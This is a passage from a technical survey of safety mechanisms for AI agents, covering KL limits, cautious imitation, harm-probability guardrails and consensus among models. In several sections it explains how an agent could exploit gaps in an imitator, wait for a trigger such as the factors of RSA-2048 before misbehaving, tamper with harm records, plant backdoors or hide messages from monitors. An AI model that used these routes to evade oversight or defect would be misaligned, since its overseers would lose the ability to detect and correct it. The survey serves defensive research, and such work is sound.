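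They also wrote that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty, which is no longer true. *DAPO* (2025), a method for training models that reason at length before answering, drops the penalty because such models have to move far from where they started. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps it for stability but periodically replaces the base with a recent copy of the agent.

Replacing the base with the agent weakens the limit. Suppose the original base gives some response one time in a million. The agent raises this to one in 1,000, becomes the new base, and then raises it to one in two. The two steps use 0.006 and 2.8 nats of KL divergence, while a direct move would have used 6.2.

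### Why an accurate imitator is a weak limit

The penalty keeps the agent close to the imitator, but safety depends on the agent's distance from the person being imitated. Suppose a pharmacist would never sell a certain combination, and the imitator gives that sale a probability of one in 1,000. By the usual measure of imitation, the imitator is 0.001 nats from the pharmacist. An agent that always makes the sale is 6.9 nats from the imitator but infinitely far from the pharmacist.

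A careful imitator will leave such gaps because, in an unfamiliar situation, it can't be sure what the person would do, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator, a Bayes mixture under the universal prior, after it has watched trusted people act. Their proof shows how an agent can exploit the gaps.

1. Take any hypothesis about the people and add code that waits for some event that has never happened. After the event, the code computes a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward.
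2. Call the length of the added code Δ bits. It has to describe the event, the reward and a target for how much reward to get, and it needs a fixed amount of code for the search.
3. Until the event, the altered hypothesis makes the same predictions as the original, so no data can change the ratio of their weights. The altered one keeps at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the weight of the original.
4. The same holds for every hypothesis. When the event happens, at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> of the mixture's total weight therefore predicts that the people will follow the plan.
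5. An agent that behaves like the imitator until the event and then follows the plan has a divergence of at most Δ bits over the rest of its life.

If Δ is 30, the altered hypotheses hold about a billionth of the weight. The imitator alone would follow the plan about once in a billion tries, but the agent can follow it every time for a single penalty of 30 bits, or 21 nats. The altered hypotheses have the same form as malign ones. A malign hypothesis needs a large share of the weight to control a Bayes mixture's most likely answer, but a tiny share is enough here because the agent searches for any behavior to which the imitator still gives some probability.

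More training data barely helps. It affects the bound only because the simplest event that hasn't happened yet takes longer to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this description length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events of the form "step T arrives". There is always some later step with a short description, such as step 10<sup>100</sup>, and a patient agent can wait for it.

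The theorem shows that such a plan exists, not that training would find it. The theorem also matters only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, which Cohen and colleagues think is plausible for an agent that can seize control of its own reward signal.

The theorem also does not show that a limit of, say, 20 nats is unsafe. If the added code took 100 bytes, Δ would be 800 bits, or about 555 nats. But the limit has to cover the agent's whole life, and an agent allowed one nat per conversation would pass 555 nats in its 556th conversation.

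### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and was also the base for the KL limit. A small program rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received the rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

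A fixed penalty per token didn't work. Once the agent found a strategy that earned high reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and with a stronger penalty the agent never learned anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a network that could not exceed a total budget per conversation and chose how much of what remained to use on each token. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of those four because it earned much less reward than the others.

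The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and a silent teacher could collect many empty replies. They used most of their budget early in the conversation to establish the silence, and continuing it then used almost none. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to make that switch or to force every reply to be empty.

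Cohen and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the agent with the larger budget, counting the base model's budget as zero.

| Comparison | Judged "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the base | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against the base | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

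Under a budget of 10 nats, if the agent always does something, the base must do it in at least one in e<sup>10</sup> (about 22,000) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. They conclude that the agent was probably further from the human writers than from the base. They didn't check the training data, so this is a guess.

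Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the total budget the same halved the budget per token, yet the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before and the 20-nat agents more often. A low average per token is therefore a poor measure of how far a model has moved.

The experiment supports one part of the argument, that an agent can easily steer an imitator into a simple behaviour its demonstrators would rarely show. It doesn't test whether an agent would wait for an unprecedented event, or whether high-reward plans are simple in general. The behaviour in the experiment was silence, which is harmless, and Cohen and colleagues say that both the base model and the training were too weak to show the full failure.

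KL penalties also have a weakness that doesn't depend on imitation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty fails when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives 1,000 points to a response that the base model gives one time in a million. An agent that gives this response 1% of the time gains 10 points on average, with a divergence of only 0.08 nats from the base model. A commenter on the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggested that the penalty mainly keeps sentences natural, and that a model can still cheat its reward but will write "long beautiful paragraphs" leading up to the cheating.

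### An imitator that underestimates

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues use Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator, with its minimum probabilities and leftover queries, as the base. Suppose a customer asks for a new combination of drugs, and the imitator has three hypotheses about the pharmacist.

| | Refuse | Phone the doctor | Sell | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (weight 0.6) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | |
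| Second (weight 0.3999) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Malign (weight 0.0001) | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Bayes mixture | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.0001 | |
| Cautious imitator, α = 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

An agent that always sells has a divergence of 9.2 nats from the Bayes mixture and an infinite divergence from the cautious imitator. While the true hypothesis is plausible, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so the agent's divergence from the imitator is at least its divergence from the person. An agent that keeps its divergence from the imitator within a budget therefore keeps its divergence from the person within the same budget. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

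The guarantee is absolute only for things the person would never do. If the person would cause some disaster with probability one in a billion, a budget of 10 nats lets the agent cause it about half the time. A budget of 0.1 nats limits the agent's probability of causing it to about 0.7%.

The repair also makes ordinary actions use up more of the agent's divergence limit, because the cautious imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1. In the table they add up to 0.8, so an agent that always acts must use up at least ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, even if it only copies the imitator. With α at 0.00001, the malign hypothesis would be plausible too, every minimum would be zero, and no action would fit within the limit. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act, and they want it to ask a person whenever it declines. They suggest counting an interrupted run as worth nothing, so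 that the agent acts whenever its limit allows. This might also teach it to steer toward situations in which it won't need to ask.

Nobody had a practical version of the cautious imitator to test when they wrote. A later theoretical paper, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), instead makes a reward-seeking agent wary of novel schemes by having it treat a large negative reward as possible, though the real environment never gives one.

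Even a perfect copy of the person would be limited in what it could do. A reader of Cohen and colleagues objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another suggested that rewards generalise further than behaviour, since people can recognise a cure for malaria without knowing how to produce one. Cohen and colleagues concede that their method could limit superhuman ability, and they aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

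*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) shows the same difficulty in four small grid worlds. In each, it compared a safe base, an agent that exploits a flaw in the reward, and an agent that does what the designers want, and checked whether any penalty weight would rank the third agent first. The penalty was on differences from the base in how often an agent reaches each situation, not on differences in single actions. With a KL penalty and agents that mostly take the best-looking action, such a weight existed in 40% of runs in one world, 50% in another and none in the other two. In runs without such a weight, any penalty strong enough to stop the cheating also ruled out the improvement.

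### Bounding the probability of harm

In a 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues also proposed limiting an agent by estimating how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold C. They compare the hypotheses, which they call theories, to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. The highest estimate on the committee can't understate the danger, but an average can if the member who is right is in the minority.

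How cautious the rule must be depends on the data. If the observations are drawn independently from the same distribution, the rule multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the harm probability that theory predicts, then uses the harm probability from the theory with the largest product.

| | Weight | Harm probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: true theory | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Early: rival theory | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
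| Later: true theory | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Later: rival theory | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Early on, the rule picks the rival and estimates the risk at 0.2, which is too low. Later it picks the true theory and gets 0.5. Once the true theory has the most weight, another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm, so the estimate can't be too low. With independent data, the true theory almost surely gains the most weight and keeps it, provided its prior weight is above zero and no two theories make identical predictions. The result doesn't establish how much data that takes.

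An agent's data are not independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. If it never sells a certain combination, theories that differ only about that combination keep the same relative weights. The true theory may then never have the highest weight, but with high probability its weight never falls far below its prior weight. Bengio and colleagues therefore take the plausible set from the imitation learner and estimate risk as the highest harm probability that any theory in the set predicts. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior weight w, this estimate is at least the true risk at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ.

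They also prove a weaker bound that doesn't need the plausible set but divides the largest product by δw. If w is 0.001 and δ is 0.01, a theory with a weight of 0.01 that predicts harm with a probability of 0.001 is enough to raise this bound to 1, which makes it useless.

A malign theory can't lower the estimate below the true risk, but it can raise the estimate and so block harmless actions. When a consensus learner queries its trusted source, the reply counts against the malign hypothesis. This rule only rejects actions, without a query, and a blocked action produces no evidence about what it would have done. A malign theory that predicts disaster from a useful action could block that action indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as the first of their open problems and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

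They also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the system records harm. Both fit the data equally well until the recording fails. A small enough α keeps both plausible, so if the first theory counts tampering as harm, the rule can block the agent's first attempt to tamper. After a successful attempt, the data would favour the second theory.

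### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a game with ten actions, each with its own average reward. The agent doesn't know the averages, but each reward it receives gives it evidence about all the actions. It starts with equal prior weight on 1,024 theories. If a single reward exceeds a set level, the game explodes and ends, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the rule rejects every action.

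They ran 10,000 episodes with each version of the rule and compared it with two others. One used the average harm probability over all theories, and the other was given the true theory. At a threshold of 0.1, the game often exploded even under the rule that used the true theory, since a 10% risk on each of 25 steps amounts to a 93% risk overall. The cautious rule blocked almost everything at one extreme of α and almost nothing at the other. In between, it performed much like the averaging rule, sometimes earning less and exploding more often. At high α, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

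The proof covers only the cautious end of this range. Since w is 1/1,024, a 99% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00001. The game also contains no theories built to mislead, so it doesn't test the rule on the hypotheses that make averaging most dangerous.

### Scientist AI

Bengio later made a harm-predicting guardrail part of a larger programme. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals and could also check what other AI agents do. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports that Canada is putting 150 million Canadian dollars into the project and that Germany has promised 100 million euros. LawZero's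 immediate goal is a guardrail that attaches to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the formal case for the design. Its Predictor estimates how probable statements are, given a fixed set of data. The data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the Predictor has to explain what people say instead of repeating it. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. A guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it doesn't. A rise from about one in 1,000 to one in 100, for example, is a tenfold increase. If the increase exceeds a set limit, the system returns "no prediction", which can trigger a fallback. As in the 2024 rule, withholding an answer doesn't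 by itself put the question to a person.

This guardrail depends on the Predictor's single estimate, which approximates a Bayes mixture, and not on the most cautious plausible theory. If malign hypotheses dominated the mixture, an accurate Predictor would reproduce their errors. The safety argument therefore assumes that the prior and the data are neutral, and that the ideal mixture would itself keep the risk below the limit. It addresses the danger that training produces a Predictor that departs from the mixture in a harmful way. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of this is at most

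C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with similar training loss, before training favours any of them. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a billion. They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors or very large ones. They expect C to be small because nothing in training favours such errors.

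The bound doesn't cover honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or agents built on top of the Predictor. The step that separates claims from facts is a list of requirements, not a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. One experimental paper on LawZero's research page found that language models could often detect artificial disturbances in their own internal signals with perfect accuracy, but it doesn't test the guardrail.

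## Consensus among neural networks

Training a neural network usually produces one predictor, but the consensus rule needs several, at least one of which must be honest and accurate. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano compared the search for a network to the search for the MAP hypothesis. He expected efficient algorithms to run a single hypothesis most of the time. Developers could train more networks and compare them, but they would need more computation and would have to show that the networks don't all make the same mistakes.

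### A hundred training runs

Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* describes possible ways to form a short list of hypotheses. A Bayesian learner could keep the 100 most probable hypotheses, or all those with a probability above 0.01%. A deep learning researcher could instead train 100 networks with different random starting weights and settings. Either way, the system would then apply the consensus rule to its candidates.

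Demski estimated that this would make the system 100 times slower. The number of networks needed depends on how often a training run produces a safe one. He thought the system would need about ten networks if one run in ten is safe, and about 10,000 if one in 10,000 is. A 99% chance of at least one safe network would require 44 networks in the first case and about 46,000 in the second, if the runs succeed or fail independently.

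He thought that assumption was probably far from true, because whether a run is safe may depend almost entirely on the training method. If a method has a 10% chance of always producing safe networks and otherwise never produces them, 44 runs still have only a 10% chance of including a safe one.

Cohen replied that the consensus algorithm is no slower than an ideal MAP predictor, because a learner must compare many hypotheses to find the best one and then only has to remember the runners-up. Demski answered that deep learning skips this comparison and instead repeatedly adjusts one network's weights to reduce its errors. The runners-up would be earlier versions of the same network, which are similar to the final one but worse, and which may already contain the beginnings of any malign structure. Training N networks separately avoids this problem, but it multiplies the computation needed for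 both training and use by N.

Cohen thought that if a search that moves in small steps can find general intelligence at all, diverse hypotheses must lie close together in the space it searches, and he did not propose training a large language model from an enormous number of starting points. Demski took him to mean that one large network may already contain an ensemble of predictors, and asked how anyone would check whether its members agreed. Cohen conceded that this might be hard. He saw his result as reducing the problem of malign hypotheses to extracting diverse models from a network, and thought that ten hours without success was no reason to abandon it. Demski said that people he knew had thought about the consensus algorithm for much longer before deciding that it led nowhere.

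Christiano was concerned about how much computation each answer requires. Under Kosoy's threshold rule, this amount grows with the ratio of the malign hypotheses' weight to the true hypothesis's weight. If that ratio is 1,000, every answer may require about 1,000 networks instead of one.

Kosoy replied that efficient algorithms can probably consider several hypotheses without running all of them in full, because a malign hypothesis is itself an efficient program that reasons about both its own world and the world it is attacking. Christiano asked whether anyone knew how to write such an algorithm, since a malign program may only need to consider a few possibilities, while a learner must search widely enough to find the right one. Kosoy had several ideas but said she was nowhere near a solution. She added that the learner needn't find every hypothesis, as long as it doesn't miss the true one.

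### An honest hypothesis with bad luck

Demski also objected that an honest hypothesis must stay on the short list throughout, so the malign ones must never predict much better than it does. In his example, a learner predicts a woman called Sally, who has opinions about flowers, butter and many other small things. No realistic hypothesis gets all of them right from the start. An honest hypothesis called Ted happens to be right about flowers, and a malign one called Jerry happens to be right about butter. Then butter unexpectedly becomes a large part of Sally's life.

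Suppose that Ted and Jerry start with equal weight, and that Jerry gives each of Sally's remarks about butter a probability of 0.9 while Ted gives it 0.5. Each remark multiplies the ratio of Jerry's weight to Ted's by 1.8. After 16 remarks, Jerry has about 12,000 times Ted's weight, and Ted falls below the 0.01% threshold. Ted may learn about butter quickly, but it has already lost the weight. If the same happens to every other honest hypothesis, the remaining hypotheses can all make the same false prediction, in which case the learner won't ask.

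Cohen replied that there should also be an honest hypothesis with knowledge of butter and a malign one with knowledge of flowers, so the learner's safety would still depend on how much weight honest and malign hypotheses have overall. This argument holds for a learner that searches every reasonable hypothesis. Cohen acknowledged that a search using less compute might find Jerry but miss the honest hypothesis with the same knowledge, and he did not claim to have a search that avoids this.

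Demski's deeper worry was that without a true hypothesis in the class, the rankings can keep changing forever, so no list is certain to be long enough. Cohen answered that in a finite run, some hypothesis is best at the end. A hypothesis rarely recovers from a vanishingly small weight, so the best one's weight can't have been too small earlier, and a low enough threshold would have kept it. Cohen also expected an intelligent system to combine a hypothesis that understands butter with one that understands flowers. Demski was unsure about this and asked for a fuller argument.

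A list of hypotheses certain to include an exact copy of a person would be impossibly long. Demski assumed, very conservatively, that a person has 100 neurons with ten meaningfully different settings each, which gives 10<sup>100</sup> hypotheses. Cohen agreed that nobody could check every hypothesis simpler than a human brain. He had meant only that imitation makes realizability reasonable in theory.

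### Measuring confidence without a list

Kosoy suggested several ways to find out how confident a network should be. Developers could train a set of networks from random starting points, with some noise in the training, and check how well they agree. They could use the neural network Gaussian process, a mathematical approximation of very wide networks that gives an uncertainty range with each prediction. They could also train a second network to fit the same data but make the opposite prediction on the question at hand. If it trained about as fast as the first, or its weights were about as large, the data would not be enough to determine the answer.

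Hubinger answered that networks from the same training process probably behave very similarly. He cited evidence that large networks vary little between training runs and will probably vary even less as they grow. A population of such networks would then agree on most questions, including those they all get wrong.

Kosoy then proposed training a single network to abstain. It would practise on artificial worlds in which the designers know the true probability q of each outcome. If it gives the outcomes probabilities p, its reward is

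1 − (1 − δ) · max [(p + ε) / (q + ε)],

where the maximum is over outcomes, and δ and ε are small constants. It receives 0 if it queries. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a perfect prediction earns 0.1. If the network gives "safe" a probability of 0.6 when the true probability is zero, it loses about 54. It should therefore query unless it is almost certain that it isn't greatly overestimating any outcome. Kosoy thought this exact formula was probably wrong but expected something like it to work.

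Hubinger objected that a network trained on a reward may not pursue that reward. It may behave well during training and wait for a sign that training is over. For example, a malign network could wait until it saw the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Nobody knew these factors, so no training environment could include them. Kosoy replied that her artificial worlds would come from the same distribution as the real one, so a network could not tell training from use. Testing it in n such worlds would reduce the chance of failure in use to about 1/n. But this argument assumes realizability, which here means that the designers' distribution of artificial worlds includes one like ours. Hubinger thought that any competitive system would have to learn from real text, which would reveal what year it is.

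Kosoy and Hubinger also disagreed about whether training could find a network that abstains. Kosoy argued that a malign network must represent that its prediction is false, so a training process that can produce such a network should also be able to produce one that uses this information to abstain. Hubinger thought a network could work out a deceptive strategy from a simple goal while running, so training might find that goal much more easily than the complicated one the designers want.

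### What agreement is worth when errors are shared

The usual measure of shared error is the average correlation ρ between two models' mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if they always coincide. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the formula for how many independent votes N correlated votes are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

As N grows, the effective number of independent networks approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation ρ of 0.1, 100 networks are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of networks is worth more than ten.

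Researchers have measured this correlation for panels of language models that judge other models' answers or label data.

| Experiment | Models in the panel | Average correlation | Equivalent independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 10 | about 0.2 | 3.5 |

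Each of the 21 panel members in *SynthAVE* paired a model with a prompt. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new family added more evidence than a new prompt. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

The formula describes how reliable a vote is. A consensus learner needs a separate risk calculation because it fails only if every network gives the same wrong answer. Suppose a system follows the consensus rule and the person it asks is always right. Suppose also that each network answers 10% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. On 4% of questions a shared blind spot makes all the networks err, and on the rest each errs independently 6.25% of the time. The correlation between their errors is then 0.375, close to the values in the table.

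| Networks | Wrong answers if errors are independent | Wrong answers with the blind spot | Questions for the person with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 4.02% | 17% |
| 9 | 1 in a billion | 4.00% | 42% |
| 100 | 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> | 4.00% | 96% |

Networks beyond the third prevent hardly any further errors, but they greatly increase how many questions the person gets. If the networks' shared blind spot is a malign hypothesis, 100 networks protect against it no better than one.

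Real panels of models also make correlated errors. The nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* were all wrong on the same 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

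Requiring all 15 models to agree would have been much safer than the vote, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The system could then have given a wrong answer on at most 1.6%, but a person would have had to answer whenever any model disagreed with the rest.

Using more accurate models may not solve the problem of shared errors. Such models make fewer mistakes, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were substantially more correlated. The same was true of models with the same developer or underlying architecture.

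### Robots that ask for help

Robotics researchers used neural networks to decide when to ask for help before anyone tried this with large language models. They started from DAgger (dataset aggregation), a 2011 method in which a robot acts, an expert labels the situations it reaches, and the robot trains on the enlarged dataset. DAgger reduces the compounding errors of imitation but needs a lot of the expert's attention.

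Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger (2016) trained one network to drive a car in a racing simulator and a second to predict when the first would differ from a reference driver by more than a set amount. The reference driver took over when the second network predicted such a difference. That driver was a program, so the experiment didn't measure human interventions. The design also depends on the second network, which can miss such differences.

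EnsembleDAgger (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) added disagreement among networks as a reason to hand control to the expert. In simulations of a pendulum and a running robot, a group of networks acted only if their average action was close to the expert's and they differed little among themselves. Checking the first condition requires knowing the expert's action, so during training this rule improves safety but doesn't save the expert much work.

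ThriftyDAgger (Hoque and colleagues, 2021) gave the robot a budget for how often it could interrupt a person. The robot asked for help if its networks disagreed strongly or if another network estimated a low chance of finishing the task. Hoque and colleagues tested the method on inserting a peg in simulation and routing a cable with a physical robot, and it succeeded every time on both tasks when a person was available to help during the test. In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a concentration task. Compared with the next best method, the robots performed 80% better and the people did 58% better on the concentration task.

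The networks in these experiments were honest but had little data on some situations. Disagreement is a useful sign of this because networks tend to make different predictions about situations they have little data on. Some newer methods don't use disagreement. The 2025 method that uses conformal prediction, for example, asks for help when the robot's situation is far from those the expert has already labelled, much like the distance test of Plaut and colleagues.

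### Language models that abstain when they disagree

The simplest design for language models puts a question to several models and accepts the answer only if they all agree. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested this with four models from different families on mathematics problems.

| Problems | Accuracy if the panel answers everything | Share answered unanimously | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
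| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2024 (a hard school competition) | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% |

On MATH-500, the panel would get about 22 of 500 problems wrong if it answered all of them. Under the unanimity rule, it answers 425 and gets about two wrong. But unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. Models that err in mathematics often reach different results because there are many ways to be wrong, but on multiple-choice questions they can all pick the same tempting option.

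Other experiments use more detailed measures than a vote count. *DiscoUQ* (2026) analyses how the models in a group disagree to estimate how likely the group's answer is to be right. On MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, this method could answer 65.6% of the questions while keeping at least 95% accuracy, compared with 40.4% for vote counting.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) presents a method that needs only two models. It measures how improbable one model's answer is according to the other, and abstains when it is too improbable. Across 15 pairs of models, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones better than the alternatives tested.

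Christiano's opaque predictor could not show whether its uncertainty came from the person or from its own ignorance. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) separates the two by comparing several open models of similar size. If one model gives varying answers when asked repeatedly, the question may have no single answer. If each model is consistent but they contradict one another, at least one must be wrong. Comparing models this way reliably found answers that a model gave confidently but wrongly, though it can't find wrong answers that all the models give.

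These experiments measure how accurate the models are on the questions they answer. They don't include a trusted source to answer the rest, or use its replies to remove unreliable models from the panel. They therefore test whether disagreement is a good trigger for asking, but not whether the trusted source is asked fewer questions over time.

### When the answer is a text or an image

Two models can write equally good replies in different words, so a rule that required identical replies would almost always abstain. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead compares the probabilities that models give to the same reply. The designers assume that at least s of their k models are safe, but don't know which.

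1. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws a reply from it.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the k models gives to that reply.
3. It divides the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and accepts the reply with that probability.
4. If it rejects the reply, it tries again. After R rejections, it abstains.

Suppose three models respond to a customer who asks for a fatal combination of drugs, and s is 2.

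| | Refuse | Phone the doctor | Sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Safe model 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Malign model | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chance of output per round | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |

Consensus sampling never sells. Each round produces an acceptable reply with probability 0.4, so the algorithm abstains 13% of the time if it is allowed 4 rounds (R = 4) and 0.6% of the time if it is allowed 10. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator would query its trusted source every time if all three models were in its plausible set, but consensus sampling can outvote the malign model because it assumes that two of the three are safe.

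Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of a harmful reply is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, where R is the number of rounds. If two models each cause harm once in a million replies, ten rounds give a limit of one in 100,000. The limit applies to each prompt separately, so the risk adds up over many prompts. The algorithm also needs the safe models to give similar probabilities to the same replies, but this overlap may be extremely small for long texts from separately trained models.

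One experiment tested consensus sampling on images that can carry hidden messages. Two sources drew ordinary images from the model Janus-Pro-7B, and a third used the same model to hide a made-up credit card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would have produced a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling produced none in 30 prompts at any setting. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the test did not address the method's main difficulty, which is sources that overlap little.

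In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) train several "teacher" networks on data from different suppliers, some of it possibly poisoned. For each possible next token, they take the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, then rescale these minimums to add up to 1. They train a single "student" network on text generated from these probabilities.

In one test, both teachers learned to end each reply with a joke, but one also learned to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". The student kept the joke in 301 of 320 replies and never used either prefix. When Narang and colleagues applied consensus sampling to whole replies from the same teachers, it abstained on all 64 requests, because each teacher's replies began with a prefix that the other would almost never produce.

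Differences in wording can also hide agreement between teachers. When one teacher introduced its jokes with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", the minimum rule kept the marker in 5 of 128 replies. After Narang and colleagues changed the rule to count similar phrases as agreement, the modified rule kept the marker in 111.

The student runs alone, which largely solves Christiano's problem with the compute needed for each answer. But it has no other network to disagree with, so it can't use disagreement to decide when to ask. The rescaling step also resolves every disagreement among the teachers without asking anyone. Because the student is itself a trained network, no proof ensures that it behaves as the teachers' consensus would.

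### Models that misbehave on purpose

Most of these experiments use models that make honest mistakes. A few include harmful models, but none trains a model to answer well until a chosen moment and then mislead.

| Experiment | Source of the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | A program that hides a number in every image |
| Narang and colleagues | Training on poisoned data |
| *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) | An instruction to disrupt the group secretly |
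| *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) | Researchers who insert advertisements and change numbers in normal replies |

The models in *Can AI Agents Agree?* come closest to strategic deception, since they are prompted, though not trained, to blend in with the others. Narang and colleagues do train harmful teachers, but in the joke test these misbehaved in almost every reply instead of waiting.

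In another test, some of the four teachers learned to give bad medical advice. When the rule accepted whatever three of the four supported, 1 answer in 80 was bad with one bad teacher, 13 in 80 with two, and 36 in 80 with three. A stricter rule, which fell back on the original model when the teachers disagreed, kept bad answers between 2.5% and 5%, even with three bad teachers. That rule relies on the original model being harmless.

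Kalai and colleagues argue that their method should work well against backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave on particular prompts. An attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s of the models. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by identifying models that seem unsafe for a task and excluding them from the group's decision.

Researchers could test this claim because they already know how to plant backdoors, as Hubinger and others did in a 2024 paper that Kalai and colleagues cite. They could give one model in a group a backdoor whose trigger never appears in ordinary use, then check whether the group abstains when the trigger appears. In a harder test, they would plant the same backdoor in every model, as a shared training process might. The models would then agree on the harmful answer, and the group would give it without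 asking anyone.

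## What deferring costs, compared across the designs

When a learner declines to answer, someone else must answer or the question stays open. The table compares the main designs. N is the number of hypotheses, t is the number of steps, and the Greek letters are defined in the sections on each design.

| Design | Who answers | When the learner asks | Limit on queries | Main assumptions | What a malign hypothesis can still do |
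|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KWIK learner (enumeration) | Any source of true answers | Two remaining hypotheses differ | N − 1 | The true hypothesis is on the list; replies contain no noise | Force one query before it drops out |
| Taylor's scheme | A person | Predictors with good scores disagree significantly | No proof | One predictor is good; questions that come up naturally are safe to ask | Choose which incoming questions the person sees |
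| Imitator of Cohen and colleagues | The demonstrator | With the probability left over after taking each action's minimum | Grows at most as t<sup>2/3</sup> | The true hypothesis is in the class, and α is far below its weight | Force queries; at most double an action's probability at one step |
| Kosoy's threshold rule | The user | Neither answer leads by more than ε | log₂(1/ε) + 2ε/δ | Designers know ε and δ; honest hypotheses are safe together; asking is safe | Force queries; suppress one when honest hypotheses nearly tie |
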